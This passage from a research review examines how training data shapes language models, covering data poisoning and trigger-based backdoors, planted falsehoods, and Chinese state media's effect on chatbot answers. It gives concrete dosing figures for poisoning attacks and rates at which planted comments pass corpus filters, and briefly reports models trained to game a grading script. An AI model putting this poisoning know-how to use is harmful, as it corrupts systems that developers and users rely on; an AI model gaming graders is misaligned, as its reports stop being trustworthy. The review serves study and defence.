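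The junk in this experiment was useless rather than false, and *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) notes that the experiment used only two artificial sources and no real web addresses. Tests with real addresses support part of the idea. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model that saw each page's address needed only 60 billion tokens to match the test scores of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Broad labels for topic, format or quality gave no such benefit. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that finer quality scores did help, so a label's detail seems to matter more than its type.

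All these results concern the speed of learning. Also, a user's question rarely comes with a web address. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that training with source labels helped when a prompt was long enough for the model to infer the missing label, and hurt when it was too short. A one-line question about a hobby may be too short for this.

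Without a label, a model can still use style as a cue. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned models on conflicting biographies of invented people. Llama 2 7B favoured the newspaper-style version over the social media version in 61% of comparisons, and correct spelling over poor spelling in 60%. The researchers then invented newspapers and varied how often other documents agreed with each. The model favoured the newspaper that agreed with the majority. This preference could protect a model from a few unreliable sources on a well-covered subject, but where most of the text is wrong, the model would favour the sources that are wrong.

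In a newer test, *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) planted false facts in a much larger model by fine-tuning it on 40,000 invented documents about each one. Making the documents look more or less credible had little effect. Every document in a set supported the same falsehood, so the set contained no competing account, which may be why credibility mattered less than in Li's experiment.

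Cues about who wrote a text can also lead a model to carry a habit from one topic to another. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) trained small models on equations from invented writers, some usually right and some usually wrong. The models could predict whether a writer would be right about an unfamiliar operation, but only if the training data contained writers who were reliable across operations. When each writer was right about some operations and wrong about others, the models had no general trait to learn. By the same logic, a conspiracy website that is wrong about everything should cause more spillover into other topics than a hobby forum that is wrong about one technique.

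### When clean text strengthens a poison

In data poisoning, an attacker places text in the training data to change a model's behaviour, often so that the change appears only after a trigger, such as a particular name in the prompt. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen this effect, although one would expect the clean data to dilute it.

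In their main experiment, they told a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. The resulting lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a model's traits can pass to a copy of itself through such seemingly unrelated data. A fresh copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of the lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

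The same 5,000 examples had no effect when the team trained on them for as many steps as it used for the largest mixture, so longer training was not the cause. Training on 20 times as many poisoned examples, with no clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers. Removing the names from all the examples also eliminated the effect.

The same pattern appeared in three other experiments:

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour measured | Poison alone | With clean examples |
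|---|---|---|---|
| Old bird names that are no longer in use | Answers as if from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that game a grading script, under an instruction to pass it | Misaligned answers under that instruction | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Images of digits with a white patch, wrongly labelled 7 | Calling other patched digits 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The effect depended on the type of clean text. General instructions and answers had no effect in the German and bird-name experiments. In the grading experiment, replacing the matching clean examples with general instructions lowered the misalignment rate from 15.7% to 9.7%, and replacing them with mathematics problems lowered it to 6.0%. The effect also required enough poisoned examples, about 500 among 100,000 clean ones in the German experiment.

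Openly bad advice had a different effect. After fine-tuning on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice alone, 19 to 25% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. Adding 30,000 ordinary examples cut this to between 3.4 and 6.4%, as expected from dilution. When the team put a meaningless tag on 6,000 risky examples and added the same ordinary text, the model gave misaligned answers 39 to 44% of the time with the tag and at most 3.6% of the time without it. The clean text confined the bad behaviour to prompts with the tag, but didn't create it.

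### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain the pattern with ridge regression, a standard method that fits weights to data while penalising large weights. Each example has a task feature, such as continuing a list of numbers, and may have a trigger feature, such as the name Michael. In the poisoned examples the two always occur together, so those examples alone can't show which one predicts the trait. The clean examples have the task feature but not the trait, so the trigger explains the trait better.

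Here is an invented example with 100 poisoned examples and a penalty of 10. The trait is 1 in every poisoned example and 0 in every clean one, and both features have a value of 1 when present. If t is the weight on the task, g the weight on the trigger and n the number of clean examples, the regression minimises:

100(1 − t − g)² + n t² + 10(t² + g²)

With no clean examples, nothing distinguishes the two features, so t = g. Setting the slope to zero gives 100(1 − 2g) = 10g, and so g = 100/210, or about 0.48. With 900 clean examples, any weight on the task causes 900 errors. The two slope conditions are then 100(1 − t − g) = 10g and 100(1 − t − g) = 910t. Together they give g = 91t, and solving them puts nearly all the weight on the trigger:

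| Clean examples | Task weight | Trigger weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 900 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

If the 900 extra examples had nothing in common with the task, the trigger weight would stay at 0.48.

In this example the trigger has a sizeable weight even without clean data, whereas Clarke's models often showed almost no effect. Their version assumes that the network represents the task much more strongly than a name, so it at first links the trait almost entirely to the task. The trait then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, which doesn't involve lists of numbers. With their illustrative constants and 5,000 poisoned examples, adding 100,000 clean examples raises the strength of the trait after the trigger from about 0.03 to 0.76.

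Measurements inside the networks fit this account. A model trained only on poisoned lists shifted slightly towards German on every prompt, too little to change its answers. The model trained on the mixture shifted strongly, but only on prompts that mentioned Michael. The regression leaves some results unexplained. It predicts that poison alone should have little effect in any quantity, but a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean data.

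### What to expect from a pocket surrounded by ordinary text

The same regression can describe a pocket if "gives advice" is the task and the hobby is the trigger. Suppose 100 documents give advice about the hobby, 20 of them dangerous, and 900 give sound advice on other subjects. The trait now averages 0.2 in the hobby documents instead of 1, so all the weights are a fifth as large. The model would give dangerous advice about 18% of the time on the hobby and 0.2% of the time elsewhere. Without the 900 other documents, the rate on the hobby would barely change, to about 19%, but the rate elsewhere would rise to about 9.5%.

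The broader accounts make somewhat different predictions:

| Account | On the pocket's topic | On other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from context | Harmful answers at about the local share | Little or no change |
| Shared features and simple rules | A change if the pocket is large enough to justify an exception | Spillover, mainly where there is little sound text to correct it |
| Source cues | More harm when a question resembles the harmful sources | Spillover where the same sources are also unreliable |
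| Contrast with clean text | An effect that can grow as similar clean text is added | Less spillover as similar clean text is added |

An experiment could separate some of these explanations by keeping a pocket fixed and varying the amount of sound advice on other subjects. Adding sound advice would leave the rate of harmful answers on the pocket's topic unchanged if only context mattered, but could raise it if contrast mattered too. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, where there is already so much ordinary advice that adding more might change little. In the worked example, 900 clean examples bring the trigger weight to 0.90, and adding more can never raise it above 0.91.

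## Do falsehoods planted in one topic change a model's answers on it?

Planted falsehoods change base models' answers, even when they make up only 0.001% of the pretraining text. It is less certain whether the effect lasts through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning removed most of it in the newest experiments, but planted preferences survived in earlier ones. Researchers planted the text in all of these studies, so none measures the effect of a concentration of falsehoods that formed naturally. Unlike the audits, however, the studies include a second model trained in the same way without the falsehoods.

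### False medical articles

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced a small part of The Pile, a widely used training corpus, with false medical articles. According to the technology news site TechSpot, they chose 60 medical concepts, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5% of the documents in The Pile refer to these concepts. The team used a language model to write false articles about some of the concepts and kept the rest as controls.

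According to the paper's supplement, the team trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens each. One was trained without the false articles. In each of the other six, false articles about one of the three fields replaced 0.5% or 1% of all training tokens. These six models gave more harmful answers about the targeted concepts, and TechSpot reports that they did so on other medical subjects too. All the prompts concerned medical concepts, so the experiment can't show whether the effect spread beyond medicine.

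The false articles made up only 0.5 to 1% of all tokens, but a much larger share of the text about their subjects. The team wrote 5,000 articles per concept and 50,000 in all, which suggests ten target concepts in each field. If all 60 concepts were equally common, any ten would account for about 0.75% of the corpus, and the false articles would make up 40 to 57% of the text about their subjects. This is only a rough estimate because some concepts are far more common than others, but the spillover probably came from subjects on which around half the text was false.

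The team then tried lower doses, including in models with 4 billion parameters and 104.7 billion training tokens. The smallest dose that significantly raised the rate of harmful answers was 0.001%, which is about a million tokens, or 1,700 articles of average length. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports an increase of 4.8%, and a digest for doctors by Carew gives a P value of 0.038.

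The 4.8% increase is almost certainly in percentage points. TechSpot reports that just over 7% of answers were harmful at this dose. A relative increase of 4.8% would be a change of only 0.3 points, and the team would have needed tens of thousands of answers to detect it, but they reviewed hundreds by hand. If the 7% and the 4.8 points describe the same model, the clean model gave harmful answers 2 to 3% of the time. A single result with a P value of 0.038 is fairly weak evidence, especially since the team searched through several doses, so the 0.001% result is less certain than the results at 0.5 and 1%.

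The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, most of which consist of exam-style questions. Alber and colleagues also tried three ways to repair the models: adding an instruction to follow the best medical evidence, putting relevant research abstracts into the prompt, and fine-tuning a model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced harmful answers. But the models had never been trained, as chatbots are, to follow instructions or use documents in their prompts, so the same measures might work better on a chatbot.

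A check of the models' output against a database of medical relationships caught 91.9% of harmful passages. However, the published accuracy figures imply that it also flagged over half of the harmless ones, and that about 70% of the test passages were harmful. Most answers in ordinary use are harmless, so most of the check's warnings there would be false alarms.

### What survives fine-tuning

Most people use fine-tuned models. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) added fine-tuning to the experiment in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were planted. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful and safe answers, and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

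They planted four behaviours, each in a separate set of models. Three depended on a trigger: writing gibberish, repeating the user's prompt, and complying with dangerous requests. The fourth, which had no trigger, was a preference for one side of a comparison. The preference was either for a product, such as HP printers over Epson, or for a false factual claim, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest.

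Gibberish, prompt repetition and the planted preferences survived fine-tuning, but compliance with dangerous requests did not. The poisoned models were no less safe than the clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. One possible reason is that the fine-tuning data contained many examples of safe responses to dangerous requests, and probably very few examples about printers or mountains. If so, bad advice about a hobby would be more likely to survive, since developers are unlikely to write safety examples about it. Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason, that their models may have been too weak to learn to answer dangerous requests coherently.

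Of the four, the planted preferences are the closest to misinformation concentrated in one topic, but the amount of planted text was very high. The team used 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, with 40 training questions for each. They planted 100 million tokens in total, so each comparison had at least a million, as much as the smallest total that had an effect in the medical experiment. With only 4,000 distinct questions and short answers, each model must have seen the same exchanges hundreds of times, and few real falsehoods dominate a subject to that extent.

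The test was also fairly easy to pass. It compared the probabilities of two ready-made answers and counted a success whenever the planted one was more likely. If a model initially gave two answers about printers similar probabilities, a small change could reverse their order. Zhang and colleagues report results only for the comparisons they planted, so the experiment can't show whether the effect spread beyond them.

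Their benchmark scores help explain why the medical benchmark scores in the earlier experiment didn't change. On ARC-Challenge, a set of mostly four-option science questions, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 25%, which is what guessing would achieve. The models Alber and colleagues tested were even smaller. If those models were mostly guessing on medical exams, false articles could hardly have lowered their scores.

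### Why 250 documents can be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether poisoning a larger model takes more planted documents in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more clean text. The planted documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

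The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The effect of the 250 documents was about the same across sizes, although they made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. For this behaviour, the attack's success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the corpus.

This result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary topics, because the trigger was a phrase that almost never occurs in normal text. Every training document that contained it turned to gibberish, however much other text the model was trained on. A falsehood about a real subject competes with true text on the same subject, and a larger corpus usually contains more of that true text.

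Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 sound pages about a hobby, and someone adds 250 dangerous ones. A second corpus is 22 times as large, roughly the difference between the smallest and largest models here, and gets the same 250 pages:

| | Smaller corpus | Larger corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger documents that turn to gibberish | 250 of 250 (100%) | 250 of 250 (100%) |
| Hobby pages with dangerous advice | 250 of 1,250 (20%) | 250 of 22,250 (1.1%) |

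A model that predicted the text perfectly would write gibberish after the trigger in both cases, but its rate of dangerous advice would fall from 20% to about 1%. The local share for a rare trigger is always 100%, so the finding that 250 documents are enough is compatible with the view that local share determines the effect.

Souly and colleagues also taught an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued its pretraining on clean text. The behaviour slowly weakened, although nothing in the clean text contradicted it. The researchers did not test whether behaviour planted in pretraining survives the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot.

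### When true text competes

Evidence on ordinary subjects is more scattered, and much of it comes from models that had already finished pretraining. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a large model on invented documents and found that false facts typically began to take hold at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents per fact. Blatantly false claims needed more documents, and more varied ones, than plausible claims did. The 2,000 to 10,000 range is 8 to 40 times the 250 documents that a trigger needed. The models, training stages and tests differed, so the ratio is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if a falsehood must overcome what the model already knows.

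Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, studied 12 disputed medical claims already on the web, such as a link between vaccines and autism. They compared how often documents in open corpora supported each claim with how models answered questions about it. Whether models repeated a claim followed the share of documents on it that were supportive more closely than the number of supporting documents. This favours measuring the dose of a falsehood by its share of the documents on its topic. But with only 12 claims and no controlled training, other differences between the claims could explain the pattern. For example, a claim that few documents support may also be one that fine-tuning data often rebuts.

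Few studies train models on real misinformation under controlled conditions. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) did so in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, using Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced some kind of legal action over fires, and police had charged 24 of them with lighting fires deliberately.

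The researchers continued the training of an existing Qwen model on text that included 100 passages from the false posts. Comparison models saw corrected versions of the posts or neutral text instead. They then asked each model for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, with 12 prompts in each of three training runs:

| Training text | Answers that asserted arson arrests |
|---|---|
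| False posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Ten of the 12 prompts never mentioned arson, yet they produced 13 of the 15 false assertions. The number of answers containing a false assertion ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12 across runs. The planted passages made up 1.76% of the data in this short training run, a far larger share than in the pretraining experiments, and they came after all of the model's other training.

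Some models also repeated the false story about arson arrests without giving the number 183. When the researchers varied the wording and the number separately, the misleading wording led to false assertions even with the correct figure of 24. A test that covered only the number of people police had charged could miss these errors.

In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false capital cities, with 1,000 statements for each. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital to the true one at least 95.8% of the time. The researchers then used a game in which a fixed rule picked a capital from eight cards based on the model's answers to yes-or-no questions. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often for these models than for models with matching true training. The usual test, in which a model chooses between a true and a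 false statement, may therefore greatly overstate how much a falsehood affects the way the model uses a fact.

Without a comparison model trained on true statements, the effects of extra training can look like spillover from the falsehoods. After training on false capitals, one model scored 4.39 points lower than before on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A model trained on the true capitals dropped by only 0.31 points less, a difference well within the margin of error. Most of the drop therefore came from the extra training, whether or not the text was true.

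### How often comments reach a corpus

Planted text has no effect on a model if filters remove it first. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on a web page would end up in a training corpus. They simulated the process on stored pages from Common Crawl and did not post anything on real websites. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

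- A crawled page has comments (0.034).
- The comment survives when software extracts the readable text (0.719).
- The page then passes the corpus builder's filters (0.055).

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

Most of the loss comes from the filters, which were taken from the Olmo 3 pipeline. Of the pages whose comments survived extraction, 28.8% passed the rules on length, symbols and repetition. The language filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of the remainder, so 5.5% passed all the filters. The filters are applied to whole pages, so a false comment under a good article has much the same chance of getting through as a true one. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, and the researchers did not consider the difference significant.

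The 0.13% is the chance for a random crawled page. A comment already on a page has about a 4% chance (0.719 × 0.055) of reaching the corpus. The 4% is more relevant to naturally occurring misinformation in comments, which is already on the page.

The 0.13% estimate may be too high for a deliberate campaign because it counts every page with comments. In a larger sample, only 23% of such pages accepted comments without an account, and counting only those would reduce the estimate to about 0.03%. Other corpora use different filters, which could raise or lower the estimate.

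Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues found that claims that one brand is better than another survived the rewriting in 65% of documents, while random gibberish survived in about 1%. Rewriting seems to remove the strange text that triggers depend on much more reliably than fluent falsehoods.

### Brand preferences in small models

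Graf and colleagues then tested the effect of the surviving text by training models of five sizes on web text with short planted passages that favoured one brand over a rival: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. Each model's training data included planted passages about only one pair. The researchers then checked whether the model gave a higher probability to a new passage favouring the promoted brand than to the same passage with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

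The table shows the change in percentage points compared with a clean model of the same size, averaged over the three pairs. The percentages in the headings are the planted text's share of pretraining tokens.

| Parameters | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Fine-tuned, 0.001% | Fine-tuned, 0.01% | Fine-tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
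| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

The largest base model shifted by 11 to 19 points. After fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples, only 2 to 3 points remained. The researchers give no margins of error, and each score is based on 20 test passages for each of three brand pairs. A shift of 2 or 3 points could easily be noise, especially since a hundredfold increase in the amount of planted text made almost no difference to it.

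Those passages were formatted as conversations between a user and an assistant, which is unusual on the web. When the researchers removed the speaker labels, the largest base model still shifted by 18.2 points at the highest dose, but its fine-tuned version shifted by −0.3 points. So there is little sign that a preference learned from ordinary-looking text survives fine-tuning in the larger models.

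This conflicts with the earlier finding that planted preferences persist in models of up to 7 billion parameters. A weaker dose can't be the reason, because at 0.1% the largest model in the brand experiment saw 52 million planted tokens about a single pair, while Zhang and colleagues used a million or two for each comparison. The two teams fine-tuned on different data, which might explain the conflicting results, but neither tested the other's data.

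### Share or count?

The brand experiment also helps to settle how to measure a dose. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest one read 20 times as much text as the smallest. The same share therefore means 20 times as many planted tokens. Sorting some of the base-model results by the number of planted tokens gives a clear pattern:

| Planted tokens | Model | Share of tokens | Shift in points |
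|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | +18.7 |

Without a trigger this time, models with similar numbers of planted tokens still shifted by similar amounts, even when those tokens' shares of the training data differed by a factor of ten. At a fixed share of 0.001%, the shift ranged from 3.0 to 11.2 points. The number of planted tokens predicts these results much better than their share does, though the 150-million-parameter model, which shifted by 16.0 points with 600,000 planted tokens, doesn't fit the pattern as well.

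This may not extend to every topic. Text that directly compares Citroen with Renault is probably scarce, and what exists doesn't all favour the same brand, so the planted passages may have had nearly as little competition as a trigger phrase. A medical falsehood that thousands of pages contradict would face more competition.

The other reason is that model size and corpus size rose together. A larger model may learn more from each planted passage, which could cancel out the effect of the extra competing text. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to keep the model and the planted text fixed and add only true text on the same subject. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean text for two model sizes, but their trigger never appeared in the clean text. The result is hard to predict, since Clarke and colleagues found that some kinds of clean text strengthen a poison.

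The number of planted articles an attack needs depends heavily on whether its success is determined by their number or by their share of the training data. Alber and colleagues estimated that their attack would take 40,000 articles against a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, TechSpot reports, which assumes that the share must stay constant. If the number matters instead, the attack would take only as many articles as in their own experiment, about a twentieth of that estimate.

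The two measures, local share and document count, conflict less for naturally occurring pockets than for planted ones. An attacker plants a fixed number of documents, so a larger corpus lowers their share but not their count. When a developer collects more of the web, it gathers more pages both from communities that give dangerous advice and from people who give sound advice, so the count of harmful pages rises while their local share stays about the same. By either measure, a bigger corpus with the same mix of pages would not make the pocket less harmful.

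### From small models to large ones

The largest model in any of the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the only planted behavior it learned was writing gibberish. The largest model tested with falsehoods that needed no trigger had 7 billion. The leading commercial models are much larger and train on far more text, so any conclusion about them depends on whether the trends continue at that scale.

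The trends give no sign that larger base models are more resistant. The trigger worked equally well from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and at the lowest dose the brand preference grew stronger with size. After fine-tuning, larger models kept less of the preference at the highest dose: the smallest brand model kept about 40% of its shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Large chatbots would show very little of a preference planted in pretraining if this trend continued, but that forecast rests on only five model sizes and three brand pairs, and the 7-billion-parameter models with lasting preferences are evidence against it.

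Zhang and colleagues also stopped training at about 5% of the length of a full run for a model of the same design. In a full run, the planted text could appear many more times, but there would also be much more true text.

Larger models also learn more facts, which might make them less likely to repeat a falsehood that contradicts the rest of their training data. This would help less on an obscure subject where most of the available text is wrong. None of the pretraining experiments varied the amount of true text on the target subject, so they can't show how much it matters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless behaviours in full-size training runs, at several doses, and measure what remains at the end. Developers could extend this by planting invented facts about both obscure and well-covered subjects in the same runs, which would test the effect of competing text.

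## Does state-controlled media in a language change what models say in it?

Chatbots give more favourable answers about China's government when people ask in Chinese than when they ask in English. Chinese state media is probably part of the reason, but nobody has measured how large a part. Its text was already on the web and in the corpora, unlike the falsehoods that researchers planted in the pretraining experiments. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced state media from training corpora to chatbot answers in six studies, five on China and one on 37 other countries.

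In the study, "state-coordinated media" means news that the state scripts or selects. It isn't always false. One scripted passage in the study is a plain report of a 2015 cut in Chinese interest rates. The worry is that a chatbot could repeat a government's view of itself as if it were neutral information, with no sign of where it came from.

### State wording in a Chinese corpus

The first study measured how much state-coordinated text a web corpus contains. It compared two collections of state-coordinated articles with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl. One collection held about 530,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other held about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

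Two documents counted as a match if their overlap in five-word sequences reached 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. To check this threshold, two research assistants read pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that in 86% of the pairs, one document had copied the other or both had copied a shared source. The other assistant's figure was 95%.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. For football and the weather, it was close to the overall rate. The political documents are therefore a pocket in the sense used earlier, with a share up to 15 times the Chinese average.

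The team compares the 1.64% with the 0.04% of documents that come from Chinese Wikipedia's website, a 41-fold difference. But the first figure counts copied wording from anywhere on the web, while the second counts only pages from one site. When the team searched for text that overlapped with Wikipedia articles in the same way, 0.13% of documents matched. By this fairer measure, state-coordinated text is still about 12 times as common as text from Wikipedia.

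Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The ten websites with the most matches supplied about 21,000 of the 3.1 million matches, although some documents had no recorded address. These ten included the sites of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer, and a site for reading fiction. Official phrases seem to spread widely across the Chinese web, so a blocklist of state websites would miss most of the documents that contain them.

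The 24% figure is a share of documents, and most of the matching documents have only some passages in common with a state article. Many are web pages that combine several unrelated items, so the share of words that match is lower. A matching document also doesn't necessarily agree with the state article, since one that quotes an official statement at length to criticise it could match too.

Other limits of the method make the figure too low. The two collections cover only part of what the state controls. The team found higher match rates when it searched for overlap with 7.2 million articles from Xinhua, the state news agency, and with transcripts of the main state television news.

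### Memorised phrases

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it this way. The second study used memorisation instead. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text almost word for word, and they do so more often when a passage occurs many times. If a model completes a distinctive phrase correctly, the phrase was probably in its training data.

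Such completions are rare, so the team chose phrases that a model was especially likely to have memorised. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text, and a similar number typical of the other text. They gave five commercial models the first ten words of each phrase, and counted a completion as memorised if changing fewer than 40% of its characters would turn it into the real ending.

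The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the general web phrases. With a stricter limit of 20%, the rate fell by about half.

Memorisation explains the models' completions of state phrases better than guessing does, because the state phrases were harder to guess than the general ones. The team checked how each phrase's opening continued in a sample of about 9.5 million Chinese documents. Only 6% of the state phrases had a single ending, compared with 44% of the general phrases.

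This is good evidence that commercial models trained on state wording, but weaker evidence that they trained on the state's own articles, because many of the phrases are slogans that appear all over the Chinese web. A model could have learned them from a company's website. The team therefore also tested longer passages, chosen at random from scripts that many newspapers had printed. Their supplement lists 50 cases in which a model completed one of these passages, including the report on interest rates.

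Neither test shows how much state text the models were trained on. The 3 to 10% is a share of phrases that the team selected for being easy to memorise, not a share of the training data. A model can also memorise a slogan without its answers to political questions changing.

### Adding state news to a model's training

The third study is the only one of the six that changed a model's training data. The team took Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese text:

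- News articles that the government had scripted.
- Other articles from state-controlled newspapers, with similar topics, dates and lengths.
- General web pages from CulturaX of similar length, excluding any that overlapped noticeably with state-coordinated text.

They then fine-tuned every version to answer questions, using the same 6,706 examples, mostly in English. They asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a model that had received only this fine-tuning.

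After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so together they contained no more than about 3.3 million tokens.

However, all three sets of text made the answers more favourable, with scripted news having the strongest effect. The 80% figure compares the model trained on scripted news with one given no extra Chinese text. Isolating the effect of state scripts requires comparing it with the models trained on other Chinese text, and that difference is smaller.

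Two of the questions show how the versions differed. These are shortened translations of their answers after 64,000 examples:

| Extra training text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | To a certain extent |
| General web pages | Yes | Yes, in a multi-party system with free voting |
| Other state-controlled news | No, its system is a hybrid | Yes, but candidates need government approval |
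| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, and the government punishes misconduct |

On the first question, the answers became more favourable as state control of the text increased. On the second, general web pages produced a more favourable answer than ordinary state-controlled news did. The ranking of the three sets is an average over many questions and doesn't hold for every question.

Scripted news may have the strongest effect because it repeats the same claims in the same words. That would fit Krestnikov's finding that small models discount random errors more readily than a single false rule. Another possible reason is that scripted news is more flattering than other news. The experiment matched the articles only on broad topics, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

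The effect was strongest in the language of the added text, simplified Chinese, and spread most to languages that share its written characters:

| Language of the question | Effect of scripted news on answers about China |
|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | Largest |
| Traditional Chinese | Large |
| Japanese | Large, but smaller than in traditional Chinese |
| Korean | Smaller |
| English, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese | Weaker |

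Answers about other countries changed much less. The effect is localised in both topic and language, with some spillover into other languages. Llama 3.1, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

### How far the experiment resembles real training

One of the paper's peer reviewers, whose comments are published with it, objected that commercial models are never trained this way. The reviewer argued that government text is a small part of those models' Chinese training data and is mixed with neutral and critical text, whereas the test model was trained on an almost uniform set of propaganda. Waight and colleagues replied that state text makes up a fairly large share of the CulturaX text about leaders and institutions. They also agreed that the experiment shows only a plausible mechanism.

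The reviewer's objection is strong. The scripted-news model's added training used only scripts, while even the highest local share in CulturaX was 24% of documents. The scripts also came near the end of the model's training, when new text tends to have more influence. Both differences should make the effect larger than it would be in a commercial model.

Fine-tuning can also weaken the effect of the scripted news. The effect shrank when the team translated the question-and-answer examples into Chinese, though there were only a few thousand and they had no particular connection to politics. Commercial developers use far more fine-tuning data, probably in many languages, so they may remove more of the effect, whether or not they intend to.

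### The same question in Chinese and English

If state text in Chinese affects commercial models, their answers should be more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this. In the first part, the team asked GPT-3.5 261 political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair was in a single language, and nine research assistants chose the answer more favourable to China without knowing which had originally been in Chinese.

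For the 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For the 191 other questions, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. The assistants still had a clear preference on many of those other questions, but some preferences were for the Chinese answer and some were against it, so they roughly cancelled out in the average.

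The second part used 828 questions about six countries and four models, with GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus as the judge. The judge had to pick one answer from each pair, even if the two were equally favourable. A coin toss on every pair would give 50%, so it helps to convert the results into a net lean, which is the share of pairs that favour the Chinese answer minus the share that favour the English one:

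net lean = 2 × (rate at which the judge picks the Chinese answer) − 100%

This assumes that the judge picks at random when there is no real difference. For the questions about China:

| Model | Judge picked the Chinese answer | Net lean |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% | 76% |

The lean is substantial in every model and stronger in each company's larger model. These numbers measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, but not by how much, so a slightly warmer adjective counts the same as a denial that China is an autocracy.

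The models also gave warmer answers about Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese. The judge chose the Chinese answer as warmer 53.5 to 77.8% of the time, depending on the model and country. Chinese state media often defends friendly governments, so this could be another effect of the same text. Answers about the United States and Britain showed no consistent pattern, but GPT-4o was also somewhat warmer about the United States in Chinese. Its Chinese answers about China may therefore be warmer partly because its tone in Chinese is generally more positive.

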